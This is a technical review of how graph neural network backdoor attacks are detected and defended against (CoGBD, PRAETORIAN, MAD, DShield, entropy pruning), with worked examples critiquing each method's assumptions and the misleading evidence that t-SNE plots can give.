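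The first sum is over real nodes v and the second is over trigger nodes g, and f outputs the probability that a node is real. On the three larger graphs, Zhang and Dai used typical nodes as real examples, meaning those whose DOMINANT error was below average or barely above it. As a result, the trigger nodes' errors on Flickr and OGB-arxiv were close to the average for clean nodes and far from OD's threshold.

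When Zhang and Dai gave this disguise more weight in training, the attack became weaker on an undefended model, and they had to compensate by increasing the weight of the terms that strengthen the trigger.

In-distribution triggers also limit what removing nodes can achieve. In *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) removed all of DPGBA's triggers from the training graph and trained a GCN on the rest. The GCN still assigned 35% of triggered test nodes on Cora to the target class, compared with 14% for random guessing. On OGB-arxiv it assigned 5.4%, compared with 2.5% for random guessing. A trigger that looks like the typical surroundings of the target class is real evidence for that class, even to a model without a backdoor, so a perfect detector that only cleans the training data would not prevent these misclassifications.

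### Three errors added together

Pan and Chen built their own defence, CoGBD, around the idea that backdoored nodes don't match their neighbourhoods. A two-layer GCN turns each node and its surroundings into a vector. From this vector, one small network reconstructs the node's features, x̂, and another reconstructs the average features of its neighbours, m̂. The node's score is

e = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖m − m̂‖² + β‖x − m̂‖²

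The first part is large if the node itself is unusual, and the second is large if its neighbours are an unusual mixture. The third compares the node's actual features with the model's estimate of its neighbours' features, so it is the part closest to feature homophily. The weights α and β can range from 1/16 to 16. Unlike DOMINANT, CoGBD doesn't reconstruct every possible link, which would mean checking more than 28 billion pairs of nodes on OGB-arxiv.

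CoGBD flags the 3% of nodes with the highest scores. On OGB-arxiv, with 565 target nodes, it found the following shares:

| Attack | Target nodes found | Trigger nodes found |
|---|---|---|
| GTA | 100% | 100% |
| UGBA | 91.27% | 100% |
| DPGBA | 85.92% | 69.27% |
| SPEAR | 100% | (none exist) |

These results don't follow the pattern in the homophily table. CoGBD found all of UGBA's trigger nodes, which had nearly normal homophily, but missed almost a third of DPGBA's, which had very low homophily. Vector length probably explains this. The score adds up squared differences, so an overlong vector produces a large error even if it points in the right direction. CoGBD also found every SPEAR target node on Flickr, although their average homophily was 0.31, just below the 0.32 of clean nodes.

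With a stricter cut-off, CoGBD flagged only the top 1% of nodes in OGB-arxiv, or about 1,710 nodes when test nodes and trigger nodes are included. For GTA, the flagged nodes included all 1,695 trigger nodes and 16 target nodes (2.85% of the target nodes). These account for almost all of the flagged nodes, so hardly any clean nodes can have scored as high. For UGBA, the top 1% included all of the trigger nodes but none of the target nodes. For DPGBA, it included only 18% of the trigger nodes and 53% of the target nodes.

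High recall can come with low precision. SPEAR has no trigger nodes, so of the about 5,080 nodes CoGBD flagged at the 3% cut-off, 565 were target nodes and the rest were clean, or roughly eight clean nodes for every target node. Pan and Chen acknowledge that precision can be low. CoGBD uses the scores to adjust how much suspicious labelled nodes influence training, rather than deleting them.

The recall figures are not very stable. For UGBA with 565 target nodes and three-node triggers, CoGBD found 91% of target nodes in the main experiment but 66% with the same settings in a separate experiment on the number of target nodes. On the smaller datasets, trigger recall was exactly 33.33% in four of nine cases, which suggests that CoGBD consistently found only one of the three nodes in each trigger.

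Pan and Chen removed the three parts of the score one at a time on OGB-arxiv and showed that each contributes. Removing the part for the node's own features raised UGBA's ASR from 3% to 56%. Removing either of the other two raised DPGBA's ASR from nearly zero to almost 80%. SPEAR's ASR stayed below 1% whichever part they removed, which fits with its target nodes being extreme outliers on that dataset.

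One result conflicts with the idea behind CoGBD. When Pan and Chen increased the size of DPGBA's triggers from one node to five, recall for target nodes rose from 62% to 94%, as expected if more foreign neighbours make a node stand out, but recall for trigger nodes fell from 100% to 18%. Each trigger node in a larger trigger has more trigger nodes as neighbours, so it fits its surroundings quite well if the trigger nodes resemble one another.

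### Nodes that are too easy to reconstruct

Yang and colleagues use this resemblance as the signal in their defence, PRAETORIAN. Nodes that are unusually easy to reconstruct get a high score for what they call internal correlation. This is compatible with OD and CoGBD because the autoencoder gets different information. OD gives it the node's own features and checks whether it can reproduce them, while PRAETORIAN hides those features and checks whether it can predict them from the surrounding nodes.

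During training, PRAETORIAN hides the features of 10% of the nodes at a time. Afterwards it hides each candidate node's features and compares the reconstruction x′ with the true features x:

L = (1 − cos(x, x′))³

S = 1 / L

S is the internal-correlation score. The cube exaggerates differences among good reconstructions. A cosine similarity of 0.5 gives a score of 8, while 0.9 gives 1,000 and 0.99 gives a million. On Cora, the full detector found an average of 92% of trigger nodes across four attacks, but 35% when the cube was removed.

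Yang and colleagues give an idealised example in which all the nodes of a trigger link to each other and have identical features. If the autoencoder can't see one of them, it only has to average the others to get the exact answer. A clean paper's neighbours give much vaguer hints about its vocabulary. The same trigger could have extreme features and fail OD's test as well, so both tests can be right about the same node:

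| Node | Expected error with features visible (OD) | Expected error with features hidden (PRAETORIAN) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical clean node | Low | Moderate |
| One of three matching trigger nodes, extreme features | High | Low |
| One of three matching trigger nodes, typical features | Low | Low |
| Single trigger node, extreme features | High | High |
| Single trigger node, typical features unlike its target node's | Low | High |

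The last two rows show why the internal-correlation score fails on single-node triggers. The autoencoder has no second trigger node to copy from, only the target node and its real neighbours, which give it little information about the features the attacker chose. The same problem can arise unintentionally. Yang and colleagues allowed three trigger nodes per target node, but the generators sometimes produced disconnected triggers, with only one node connected to the target node.

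Yang and colleagues also ran PRAETORIAN with this score alone. It found these shares of the trigger nodes:

| Attack | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA | 67% | 67% | 89% | 83% |
| GTA | 46% | 16% | 39% | 0% |
| UGBA | 94% | 19% | 97% | 91% |
| DPGBA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |

Of these attacks, DPGBA is the hardest for OD to detect and the easiest for the internal-correlation score, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its densely connected triggers. GTA is the easiest for OD and the hardest for the score. On OGB-arxiv, the score found none of GTA's trigger nodes, and the attack still succeeded 96% of the time. Against UGBA on Pubmed, the score's precision averaged exactly 60% over five runs, which suggests that it found only trigger nodes in three runs and nothing in the other two.

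Yang and colleagues attribute poor results against both GTA and UGBA on Pubmed and OGB-arxiv to single-node triggers, but the score found 91% of UGBA's trigger nodes on OGB-arxiv. UGBA's similarity penalty may explain this. If the attacker forces a trigger node to resemble its target node closely, the autoencoder can reconstruct it from the target node alone. On Pubmed, where genuine neighbours are much less alike, a looser resemblance is enough to get past Prune, and it would give the autoencoder less information for reconstructing the trigger node.

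A trigger can also have several connected nodes and still be hard to reconstruct. Yang and colleagues prove that a trigger node gets a high score if the other trigger nodes are close enough for the autoencoder to use, their features determine the hidden ones, and training has found a good way to reconstruct the hidden features. An effective trigger need not meet these conditions. For example, three trigger nodes with unrelated features could flip a prediction together even though none of their features can be predicted from the others. The proof also sets no upper limit on the scores of clean nodes, so it can't guarantee that the scores separate trigger nodes from clean ones.

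To test this connection, Yang and colleagues took 1,000 three-node triggers from four attacks on Cora and Pubmed and ran the backdoored model on all eight combinations of each trigger's nodes. This let them isolate the part of the trigger's effect that appears only when at least two of its nodes are present. They did the same for clean subgraphs of equal size. The average internal-correlation score of a group of nodes had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the strength of this joint effect, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was positive in all 40 runs and ranged from 0.44 for DPGBA on Cora to 0.86 for UGBA on Pubmed.

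That last figure is surprising because the score alone found only 19% of UGBA's trigger nodes on Pubmed. A score can rank groups of nodes well overall and still not put enough trigger nodes at the very top to flag them. PRAETORIAN therefore combines this score with a second one, which measures how much a node influences its neighbours' predictions. With both scores, it found 94.5% of UGBA's trigger nodes on Pubmed and 89% of GTA's on OGB-arxiv.

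## Target nodes drifting towards the attacker's class in embedding space

A defender can also train a model on the poisoned graph and examine the embeddings it computes. The model predicts a node's class from its embedding, so if a trigger changes the prediction, it must have changed the embedding too. The target node may not look unusual, however, because the attack moves it towards a region that already contains many clean nodes.

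### Which way an embedding has to move

Pan and Chen work out the change for a simplified network without nonlinear steps. In such a network, a node's embedding is a weighted sum of features:

h(v) = Σ π(v, u) · x(u), summed over all nodes u

Here π(v, u) is the weight with which the features of node u reach node v after all the layers. It is zero for nodes that are too far away. An attack can change these weights to π′ by adding edges, and it can change the features of node u by Δx(u). Subtracting the old embedding from the new one gives

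Δh(v) = Σ (π′(v, u) − π(v, u)) · x(u) + Σ π′(v, u) · Δx(u)

The first sum is the effect of the new edges, and the second is the effect of the altered features. The first sum is zero for a feature-based attack like SPEAR, and the second is zero for an attack that only adds trigger nodes.

With a single layer that takes a plain average, the formula becomes very simple. Suppose a node and its four neighbours have average features m, and the attacker links k trigger nodes with average features t directly to the node. Then

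Δh = k / (5 + k) · (t − m)

The embedding moves in a straight line from m towards t. One trigger node moves it a sixth of the way, and three move it three-eighths. If the attacker instead changes the node's own features by Δx, the embedding moves by Δx/5.

The next step is to find which movements help the attacker. The network gives class c the score w(c) · h, where w(c) is a weight vector learned in training, and converts the scores into probabilities p(c). Let w̄ be the average of all the weight vectors, weighted by the node's current probabilities. Pan and Chen differentiate the loss −log p(t), where t now stands for the target class, and get w̄ − w(t). A small movement can therefore raise the probability of the target class only if

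(w(t) − w̄) · Δh > 0

If the model is almost certain of a node's true class, w̄ is close to that class's weight vector, so the required direction leads from the true class to the target class. Target nodes from different classes therefore have to move in different directions. In a clean-label attack, the model may already assign the training graph's target nodes to the target class, in which case w̄ is close to w(t) and these nodes hardly need to move.

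Pan and Chen derive the condition as an approximation for small movements, but in this network it also holds for large ones. The loss is a convex function of h, so it never falls below its tangents. Any movement that raises the target probability must therefore meet the condition, whatever its size.

Meeting this condition does not guarantee a successful attack. Suppose three classes have weight vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, so that the embedding is a list of the three scores. A node scores 3 for its true class and 1 for each of the others, which gives the target class a probability of about 11%. Adding 1 to the target score raises this to 24%, but the prediction flips only if the attacker adds more than 2. Adding 1 to the target score and 1.1 to the true class's score also meets the condition but slightly lowers the target probability.

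Training on the planted labels turns the weight vector w(t) towards whatever the triggers add to the embeddings, so the attacker doesn't have to aim at a fixed direction. This helps explain how SBA's random triggers can work.

The condition concerns only one direction in a space that usually has many. The model could assign a target node to the target class whether the node ends up among the clean members of that class, far beyond them, or off to one side, but it would be an outlier only in the last two cases.

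### Long edges in the embedding space

In *Sanitizing Backdoored Graph Neural Networks*, Zhao and colleagues made two-dimensional plots of a GNN's final-layer outputs, before conversion to probabilities, for the attacks GTA, DPGBA and both versions of UGBA. They concluded that the embeddings of trigger nodes and target nodes differ significantly from those of clean nodes.

In a standard GCN, these outputs are the class scores, so they contain the same information as the predicted probabilities. A node that the model confidently assigns to the target class will always have different scores from a node it assigns to another class. Comparing backdoored nodes with clean nodes of the target class would be more useful, but Zhao and colleagues discuss the clean nodes as a single group.

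Their detector, MAD, doesn't use the plot. It trains a GCN on the labels as given and measures the distance between the embeddings of the two nodes on every edge:

d(u, v) = ‖h(u) − h(v)‖

It then deletes the longest 3% of edges on Cora and Pubmed, and the longest 1% on Flickr and OGB-arxiv. This resembles Prune, but it compares embeddings rather than raw features and accounts for vector length.

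Zhao and colleagues reason that trigger nodes are generally farther from clean nodes in embedding space. But the most important edge joins a trigger node to its target, and message passing makes their embeddings more alike. In the one-layer example, suppose the target and its real neighbours all have features m, and a single trigger node with features t links only to the target.

| Edge | Distance between features | Distance between embeddings |
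|---|---|---|
| Trigger node to target node | ‖t − m‖ | ⅓ ‖t − m‖ |
| Target node to a real neighbour | 0 | ⅙ ‖t − m‖ |

In the raw features, only the trigger edge is unusually long. After one round of averaging, it is only twice as long as the target node's genuine edges, which have grown because the target node has moved away from its neighbours. Training on the planted labels could even make the trigger edge shorter than the genuine edges, because it pulls the trigger node and the target node towards the same class while the genuine neighbours stay in another.

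The test nevertheless sharply lowered DPGBA's ASR on all four datasets, as the feature check did. Zhao and colleagues tried it without MAD's other checks only on this attack. The drop suggests that many trigger edges were among the longest, because deleting a target node's genuine edges would only have strengthened the trigger.

The weakest result was on OGB-arxiv, where an ASR of about 15% remained, though the complete detector lowered it to 0.01%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the dataset's 40 classes make distances between embeddings less distinctive, but they did not test this. The stricter cut-off can't be the only reason, since they also used it on Flickr.

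### Target nodes that blend into the target class

A model trained on poisoned labels learns to treat target nodes as members of the target class. The better the attack works, the less reason there is to expect their embeddings to stand out from the rest of that class.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) illustrate this drift in *DShield*, using the Cora dataset and three attacks, GTA, UGBA and GB-FGSM, the last of which attaches a single trigger node. They planted 10 target nodes, trained a two-layer GCN, and plotted the first layer's outputs for all labelled nodes. The target nodes clustered near the clean nodes of the target class, as researchers had already seen with poisoned images.

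Yu and colleagues then trained a second model on the same graph without any labels, using an existing method called GraphCL. It makes two altered copies of the graph, in this case by dropping 20% of the edges and hiding 20% of the features. It then trains the network to give each node similar vectors in both copies and different nodes different vectors. This training doesn't reward the model for putting target nodes near the target class, and in the resulting plots they were far from it. Plots for SBA and the feature-based attack by Xu, Xue and Picek showed the same pattern.

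Yu and colleagues call this mismatch between a node's content and its label semantic drift. The name is a little confusing, because the evidence for it is that the target nodes move towards the target class in the model with labels but not in the one without. The trigger still affects their embeddings in the model without labels, since message passing mixes in its features.

### Subtracting one set of distances from another

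DShield turns this contrast into a detector. It handles each label separately, because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose. For all the nodes with a given label, it computes the squared distance between every pair of embeddings, once in the model trained with labels and once in the model trained without them. It then subtracts the first from the second and replaces negative results with zero:

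D(semantic) = max( D(without labels) − D(with labels), 0 )

An entry is large if two nodes are far apart in content but training on the labels has pulled them together. Some invented distances show what this looks like:

| Pair of nodes with the same label | Without labels | With labels | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two typical clean nodes | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A clean node and a target node | 9 | 1 | 8 |
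| Two target nodes from the same original class | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A typical clean node and an unusual clean node | 9 | 1 | 8 |

The last row is likely to cause false alarms. A genuine member of a field may have an unusual vocabulary, and training on its correct label will pull it towards its class just as a planted label pulls a target node. The subtraction also assumes that the two models produce distances on a similar scale. If all distances were ten times smaller in the model without labels, nearly every entry would be zero, and the published formulas don't rescale the distances.

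DShield only compares labelled nodes, so it can find target nodes but not the trigger nodes attached to them, which usually have no label.

The model trained without labels must also be able to tell the classes apart by content alone. Ordinary contrastive training treats every other node as different, including nodes of the same class, and so pushes some similar nodes apart. To counteract this, Yu and colleagues also trained the network to reconstruct each node's features from a partly hidden embedding. They also replaced random dropping of features and edges with a scheme that preferentially keeps features that matter for the prediction and edges between similar nodes.

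DShield needs both additions to stop UGBA on OGB-arxiv, the largest dataset. UGBA's ASR there was 74% without the reconstruction task and 96% with random dropping, but zero with the full version of DShield. However, the improved dropping scheme takes its similarities from the backdoored model and its feature importances from the poisoned labels. The second model therefore still depends partly on the attacker's labels, even though its training objective doesn't contain them.

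### Over-reliance on a few features

The subtraction should show little in a clean-label attack, because the target nodes already belong to the target class and are probably close to its other members with or without labels. DShield therefore has a second test for what Yu and colleagues call attribute over-emphasis, in which the backdoored model relies too heavily on the features the attacker altered.

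Target nodes have been observed drifting towards the attacker's target class in embedding space under two attacks, GCBA and PerCBA, which change the features of nodes in that class and add no nodes. GCBA chooses the changes that make a node's embedding resemble the embeddings of that class, while PerCBA trains a generator to produce the changes.

To measure over-emphasis, DShield differentiates the backdoored model's loss for each labelled node with respect to each of the node's features. The sign of the result shows whether a feature supports the node's label or counts against it. DShield keeps the values of the supporting features and sets the rest to zero. (The published formula keeps features with a positive gradient, which are the ones that would increase the loss, so the sign is presumably a slip.)

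A graph neural network usually uses varied features to classify clean nodes. It might classify one paper on neural networks by the words "neuron" and "layer", and another by "perceptron" and "training". It classifies poisoned papers by the features that the attacker altered in all of them, so the lists of features supporting their labels resemble each other more than they resemble the lists for clean papers.

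Comparing these lists directly works badly, because distances between points become less informative when each point has over a thousand coordinates. DShield first compresses the lists with UMAP, a common method for plotting high-dimensional data in two dimensions, and then computes the distance between every pair. On Cora, UMAP visibly widened the gap between clean and poisoned nodes. When Yu and colleagues left it out, GCBA's attack success rate rose from 1% to 75% on Cora and from 2% to 16% on Pubmed. On Flickr, the rate was below 2% with or without UMAP.

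Yu and colleagues used fairly large triggers in these experiments. The triggers had 200 features in the Cora plots, about 14% of the total, and from 100 to 350 in later tests. In Pan and Chen's experiments, SPEAR altered only 2% of the features, or about 29 on Cora. Neither group ran DShield against SPEAR, so it is unclear whether the test for over-emphasis would detect so few altered features. SPEAR's target nodes do have false labels, however, so the subtraction might still identify them.

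### From outliers to a target class

The defender doesn't know whether the attack is dirty-label or clean-label, so DShield adds the two matrices, weighting each in proportion to the standard deviation of its entries. If the standard deviations are 3 and 1, for example, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The idea is that a matrix with more variation contains more information, although a matrix can also vary more because its distances are on a larger scale.

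HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, then searches the nodes of each label for a dense group and treats everything outside it as an outlier. DShield sets the minimum group size to just over half the nodes with that label, so there can be only one group. This assumes that the attacker controls at most half the nodes of any label. If the attacker controlled more, the poisoned nodes could form the main group and make the clean ones outliers.

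The rule can also produce outliers when there is no attack. If a research field has two distinct subfields, with 55% of the papers in one and 45% in the other, DShield may flag the whole smaller subfield as suspicious. Discarding the outliers of every label would waste many correct labels, so DShield tries to identify which label is under attack.

For each label, DShield trains another model to classify the main group correctly and the outliers incorrectly. It then scores the label by the average squared distance of the outliers from the centre of the main group. A label is suspicious if its score is too many median absolute deviations from the median score of all the labels. The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the scores from their own median, and the published example command uses a threshold of 2.5. DShield treats the outliers of labels that are not suspicious as clean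 again.

This last test is unreliable on datasets with few classes. Pubmed has three, and the median absolute deviation of three scores is the smaller of the two gaps between neighbouring scores. The test therefore flags a label whenever the larger gap is more than 2.5 times the smaller one. Three random numbers between 0 and 1 meet that condition 57% of the time, so DShield could easily and wrongly identify a target class in a clean graph.

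Finally, DShield trains a new model with the loss

L = L(clean) − γ · log L(flagged)

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on the nodes that DShield treats as clean. The second is the loss on the flagged nodes, computed using only the edges that touch them. Because the second term is subtracted, the total loss falls when the model gets the flagged nodes' labels wrong. Yu and colleagues added the second term because some triggers, such as GB-FGSM's, are optimised so well that they can fool even a model without a backdoor.

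### How well DShield works

Yu and colleagues tested 21 attacks on seven datasets. Twelve were existing attacks on single nodes, five were combinations or attacks designed to defeat DShield, and four were attacks on whole graphs. The table gives the ASR for some of the single-node attacks on a GCN, first with no defence and then with DShield. The TRAP attack uses a surrogate model to build a different trigger for each target node.

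| Attack | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA | 53% → 1% | 63% → 36% | 99% → 0% | 85% → 0% |
| GTA | 96% → 1% | 97% → 1% | 95% → 0% | 52% → 1% |
| UGBA | 98% → 1% | 93% → 2% | 95% → 3% | 99% → 0% |
| GB-FGSM | 97% → 3% | 100% → 1% | 100% → 0% | 83% → 36% |
| TRAP | 20% → 13% | 48% → 46% | 19% → 6% | 7% → 0% |
| DPGBA | 96% → 3% | 87% → 0% | 20% → 0% | (not reported) |
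| GCBA (clean-label) | 82% → 1% | 79% → 2% | 60% → 2% | 27% → 0% |
| PerCBA (clean-label) | 85% → 3% | 100% → 8% | 7% → 0% | 18% → 0% |

DShield's best-known result is against UGBA on Cora, where it reduced the ASR to 1.33%, compared with 54.47% for Prune, the next-best defence. That gap depends on which defences are compared. Yu and colleagues tested DShield against six others, but not against OD, an outlier detector that had already reduced UGBA's ASR to 0% in tests by Zhang and Dai. DShield's results on clean-label attacks are more distinctive, since several of the other defences left GCBA's ASR on Cora at around 80% or higher.

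In some entries, the attack rarely succeeded even with no defence. DPGBA's success rate on Flickr was only 20%, compared with 96% in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. One possible reason is that Yu and colleagues gave DPGBA a single trigger node instead of the usual three.

A control experiment helps interpret the Pubmed column. Yu and colleagues trained a model on a graph without triggers, then attached triggers to test nodes. For four of the five attacks they tested this way, the model still assigned 38% to 40% of the triggered nodes to the target class. The 36% for SBA and the 46% for TRAP are thus close to what a model with no backdoor might produce.

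Most of DShield's other results on Pubmed are far below that level. Removing poisoned labels can't explain this by itself, because even perfect removal would presumably leave a model that behaves like the one in the control experiment. The extra reduction probably comes from the term that rewards the final model for getting flagged nodes wrong, which trains it to avoid the target class when the input contains something like a trigger.

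A low ASR is therefore poor evidence that DShield identifies target nodes precisely. Yu and colleagues credit their results to precise identification, but they don't report precision or recall separately. They give only the F1 score, which combines the two, for UGBA and GCBA on Cora at different thresholds for choosing the target class. The score rises with the threshold, then falls once the threshold is too high for DShield to flag any label.

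A defence could stop an attack despite a mediocre F1 score. Suppose 80 nodes have the target label, 10 of them poisoned, and DShield flags 30 nodes, including all 10 poisoned ones. Its recall is then 100%, its precision 33% and its F1 score 50%. Discarding the flagged nodes' labels would remove every planted label, along with 20 genuine ones.

DShield lowered clean accuracy only slightly against UGBA on Cora, from 83.0% to 82.2%. Among the existing attacks, the largest losses were also on Cora, from 84.6% to 78.3% under DPGBA and from 84.7% to 78.6% under MLGB, an attack with several target classes. On Flickr, accuracy hardly changed, and on OGB-arxiv it sometimes rose by about three percentage points. Yu and colleagues attribute the losses to genuine links between target nodes and clean nodes, through which the penalty on flagged nodes spreads. All these figures come from graphs under attack,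 so they don't show how DShield would affect accuracy on a clean graph.

DShield is also slower than Prune, which takes under four seconds on every dataset. DShield took about a minute on Cora and 20 minutes on OGB-arxiv, although a version with faster clustering and compression software finished OGB-arxiv in three minutes.

For whole graphs, Yu and colleagues compared graph embeddings instead of node embeddings. This reduced attack success rates from 97% or more to below 5% on all three datasets. However, even with no defence, the models' clean accuracy was below 40% on two of the datasets.

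### What two-dimensional plots can prove

The case for semantic drift begins with plots made by t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data on a plane. For each point i, t-SNE converts the distances to all other points into shares that add up to 1:

p(j | i) = exp(−d(i, j)² / 2σ(i)²) / Σ exp(−d(i, k)² / 2σ(i)²)

The sum runs over all points k other than i, and t-SNE sets σ(i) separately for each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. It then arranges the points on the plane so that their new distances give similar shares.

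*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that the width of a gap in a t-SNE plot is unreliable. Adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves t-SNE's similarity shares unchanged, because the numerator and denominator of each share shrink by the same factor. Suppose the squared distances are 1 within groups and 4 between them, so that points in different groups are twice as far apart as points in the same group. Adding 100 to each gives 101 and 104, so points in different groups are now only 1.5% farther apart, but t-SNE can draw exactly the same picture. A wide gap between the target nodes and the target class can therefore appear even when the difference in the actual embeddings is very small.

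A t-SNE plot can also hide real outliers. A point's shares add up to 1 however remote it is, so t-SNE has to put it near something. Bergam and colleagues took 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent. Many of the fraudulent records were far from the rest in the original data, and principal component analysis, an older method that projects data along its directions of greatest variation, mostly kept them apart. t-SNE mixed them in with the legitimate records. Target nodes are a similarly small minority, so plots that show them beside the target class don't prove that they are close to it, either.

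*Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (Liu, Ma and Zhong, 2024) found that t-SNE and related methods can make overlapping groups look clearly separate. In tests with photographs, t-SNE put ambiguous images firmly inside one cluster or another. A target node that the trigger has moved only halfway to the target class could similarly appear to have moved all the way, or not at all. These methods can also break a uniform group into small, meaningless clusters, especially at settings that give each point few neighbours. Liu and colleagues suggest checking for such errors by measuring how far a point moves in the plot when its original position changes slightly.

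UMAP has similar weaknesses. In tests by Bergam and colleagues, it produced much the same plot for a dataset with strong clusters and an artificial one with very weak clusters. DShield uses UMAP as part of its detector, so exaggerating a real difference between clean and poisoned nodes helps it find the poisoned ones. But UMAP could also exaggerate an accidental difference among clean nodes.

Earlier mathematical work showed that t-SNE preserves clusters that are round and far enough apart in the original data. A t-SNE plot is therefore a reasonable way to look for patterns, provided that the researcher then measures them in the original space.

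For six attacks on Cora, Yu and colleagues compared the entries of the distance matrices and found large values between clean and target nodes. For the four dirty-label attacks, this is better evidence than the plots because it doesn't rely on a two-dimensional projection. But for the two clean-label attacks, the distances come from data that UMAP had already compressed.

Yu and colleagues' tests of DShield's components also show that a detector can fail even when target nodes look well separated in a plot. With plain GraphCL, which drops edges and features at random, UGBA's target nodes on Cora looked clearly separate from the target class. But when they used random dropping in DShield itself, UGBA still succeeded on 64% of triggered nodes.

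## Abnormally confident predictions for one class

The last step of a GNN turns a node's embedding into class probabilities, and backdoored nodes tend to get a very high probability for the target class. This extra confidence is a by-product of training. The attack only needs the target class to have the largest probability, even if the margin is small.

Attackers and defenders normally train with the cross-entropy loss, which for one node is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the node's label. With two classes, a probability of 0.51 is enough to flip a prediction, but the loss is then 0.67. It falls to 0.11 at a probability of 0.90 and to 0.02 at 0.98, so training keeps raising the probability long after the prediction flips. The slope of the loss with respect to the class's score is p − 1, which moves toward zero as p grows but never reaches it.

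The attacker trains the trigger generator to lower this loss on a surrogate model, and the defender later trains the final model to lower it on the planted labels. The attacker also has reason to want a wide margin, because they don't know the final model and a trigger that barely flips the surrogate's prediction could easily fail on a different network.

Large feature values raise confidence too. Suppose a trigger node's three class scores are 2, 0 and 0, which gives the target class a probability of 79%. In a network without constant terms, doubling every feature value in the trigger node's surroundings doubles the scores to 4, 0 and 0 and raises the probability to 96%. UGBA's overlong feature vectors could therefore produce near-certain predictions without pointing any more precisely towards the target class.

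### The averages for trigger, target and clean nodes

In *Sanitizing Backdoored Graph Neural Networks*, Zhao and colleagues averaged the predicted probabilities of trigger, target and clean nodes under GTA, DPGBA and both versions of UGBA. They report that trigger and target nodes had an abnormally high average probability for the target class, far from the average for clean nodes.

Much of this gap would exist even if backdoored nodes were no more confident than others. Suppose the target class contains a fifth of the clean nodes, and the model gives it a probability of 90% for each of its members and 5% for every other node. The average for all clean nodes is then

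0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22

If the model predicted the target class for a trigger node with 90% confidence, that would be four times the clean average but the same as for an ordinary member of that class. The averages show that the attack works, but not that backdoored nodes stand out within the target class.

### Measuring confidence with entropy

A defender doesn't know the target class, so they need a measure of confidence that works for any class. Zhao and colleagues use prediction entropy,

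H = −Σ p(c) · log p(c), summed over all classes c

where p(c) is the predicted probability of class c and log is the natural logarithm. Entropy is zero if one class has all the probability and highest if every class has an equal share.

| Predicted probabilities | Classes | Entropy | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 3 | 0.11 | 1.10 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 3 | 0.39 | 1.10 |
| 0.90, 0.10, 0 | 3 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
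| 0.90, with the rest spread evenly | 40 | 0.69 | 3.69 |

The last three rows have the same top probability but different entropies, because entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. An entropy threshold chosen for Pubmed, which has three classes, would therefore mean something different on OGB-arxiv, which has 40.

### Deleting the most confident nodes

In this test, the defender trains a stand-in for the final model, which Zhao and colleagues call a ShadowGNN, using the poisoned graph and the labels as given. The defender then computes the entropy of every node's prediction and deletes the nodes with the lowest entropy, along with all their edges. This removes 3% of nodes on Cora and Pubmed, and 1% on Flickr and OGB-arxiv.

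Zhao and colleagues tried this test by itself against only one attack, DPGBA, as they did with each of their detector's other two checks. The ASR again fell sharply on all four datasets, while clean accuracy stayed about the same.

Most of the deleted nodes may well have been clean. On Pubmed, 3% of the training graph is about 480 nodes. The attack involved 40 target nodes with three trigger nodes each, or 160 nodes in total, so at least two-thirds of the deleted nodes were not part of it.

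Zhao and colleagues also varied the threshold, but their description of the result conflicts with how the test works. They write that DPGBA's ASR drops from more than 80% to less than 1% when the threshold decreases to 0.2 on Cora and 0.4 on Flickr. The test deletes nodes with an entropy below the threshold, so lowering it should delete fewer nodes and leave more of the attack in place. "Decreases" is probably a slip for "increases", because they also describe this trend as the opposite of the one for their other two thresholds, where a higher threshold meant a higher ASR.

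Cora and Flickr both have seven classes. If the remaining probability is spread evenly, an entropy of 0.2 corresponds to a top probability of about 97%, and 0.4 to about 93%. The highest threshold in this experiment deleted 3% of nodes, so no more than 3% of nodes in either dataset can have been that confident.

An ASR below 1% on Cora is surprisingly low, since Zhang, Lin and colleagues still measured 35% after removing every DPGBA trigger from the training graph. The entropy test probably also deleted triggers from the test nodes, though the two experiments may differ in other ways.

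### Which clean nodes to compare with

Some clean nodes are easy to classify. A paper that is full of terms from one field and cites only papers in that field should get a confident prediction from any good model. Deleting the nodes with the lowest prediction entropy removes these clean nodes first, unless the predictions for backdoored nodes are even more confident.

Training also makes the model more confident about labelled nodes, whether or not their labels are correct. Target nodes carry planted labels, so the model is trained to give them a high probability for the target class. Most clean nodes have no label, so comparing target nodes with all clean nodes mixes this effect with the effect of the backdoor. It is fairer to compare them with clean training nodes that have the same label. If the model's average confidence is 95% for those clean nodes and 96% for target nodes, confidence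 is nearly useless for finding target nodes, even if the average is much lower for the rest of the graph.

Trigger nodes usually have no label, so they need a different comparison group. The attacker attaches them to a target node, so they are close to a labelled node. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer* that test nodes farther from the training nodes are more under-confident. They attribute this to message passing, which makes nearby nodes' embeddings more like those of the training nodes. Trigger nodes should therefore be compared with unlabelled clean nodes that are just as close to a labelled node and get the same predicted class. Zhao and colleagues report neither comparison.

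### When high confidence is rare

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80% of the predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Here confidence means the probability of the predicted class. Researchers usually summarise the mismatch as the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the predictions into groups B with similar confidence, then compute

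ECE = Σ (|B| / N) · |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|

where N is the total number of predictions. If half the predictions have a confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.8, and the other half have a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.95, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 12.5%. This model is under-confident, because it is right more often than its confidence suggests.

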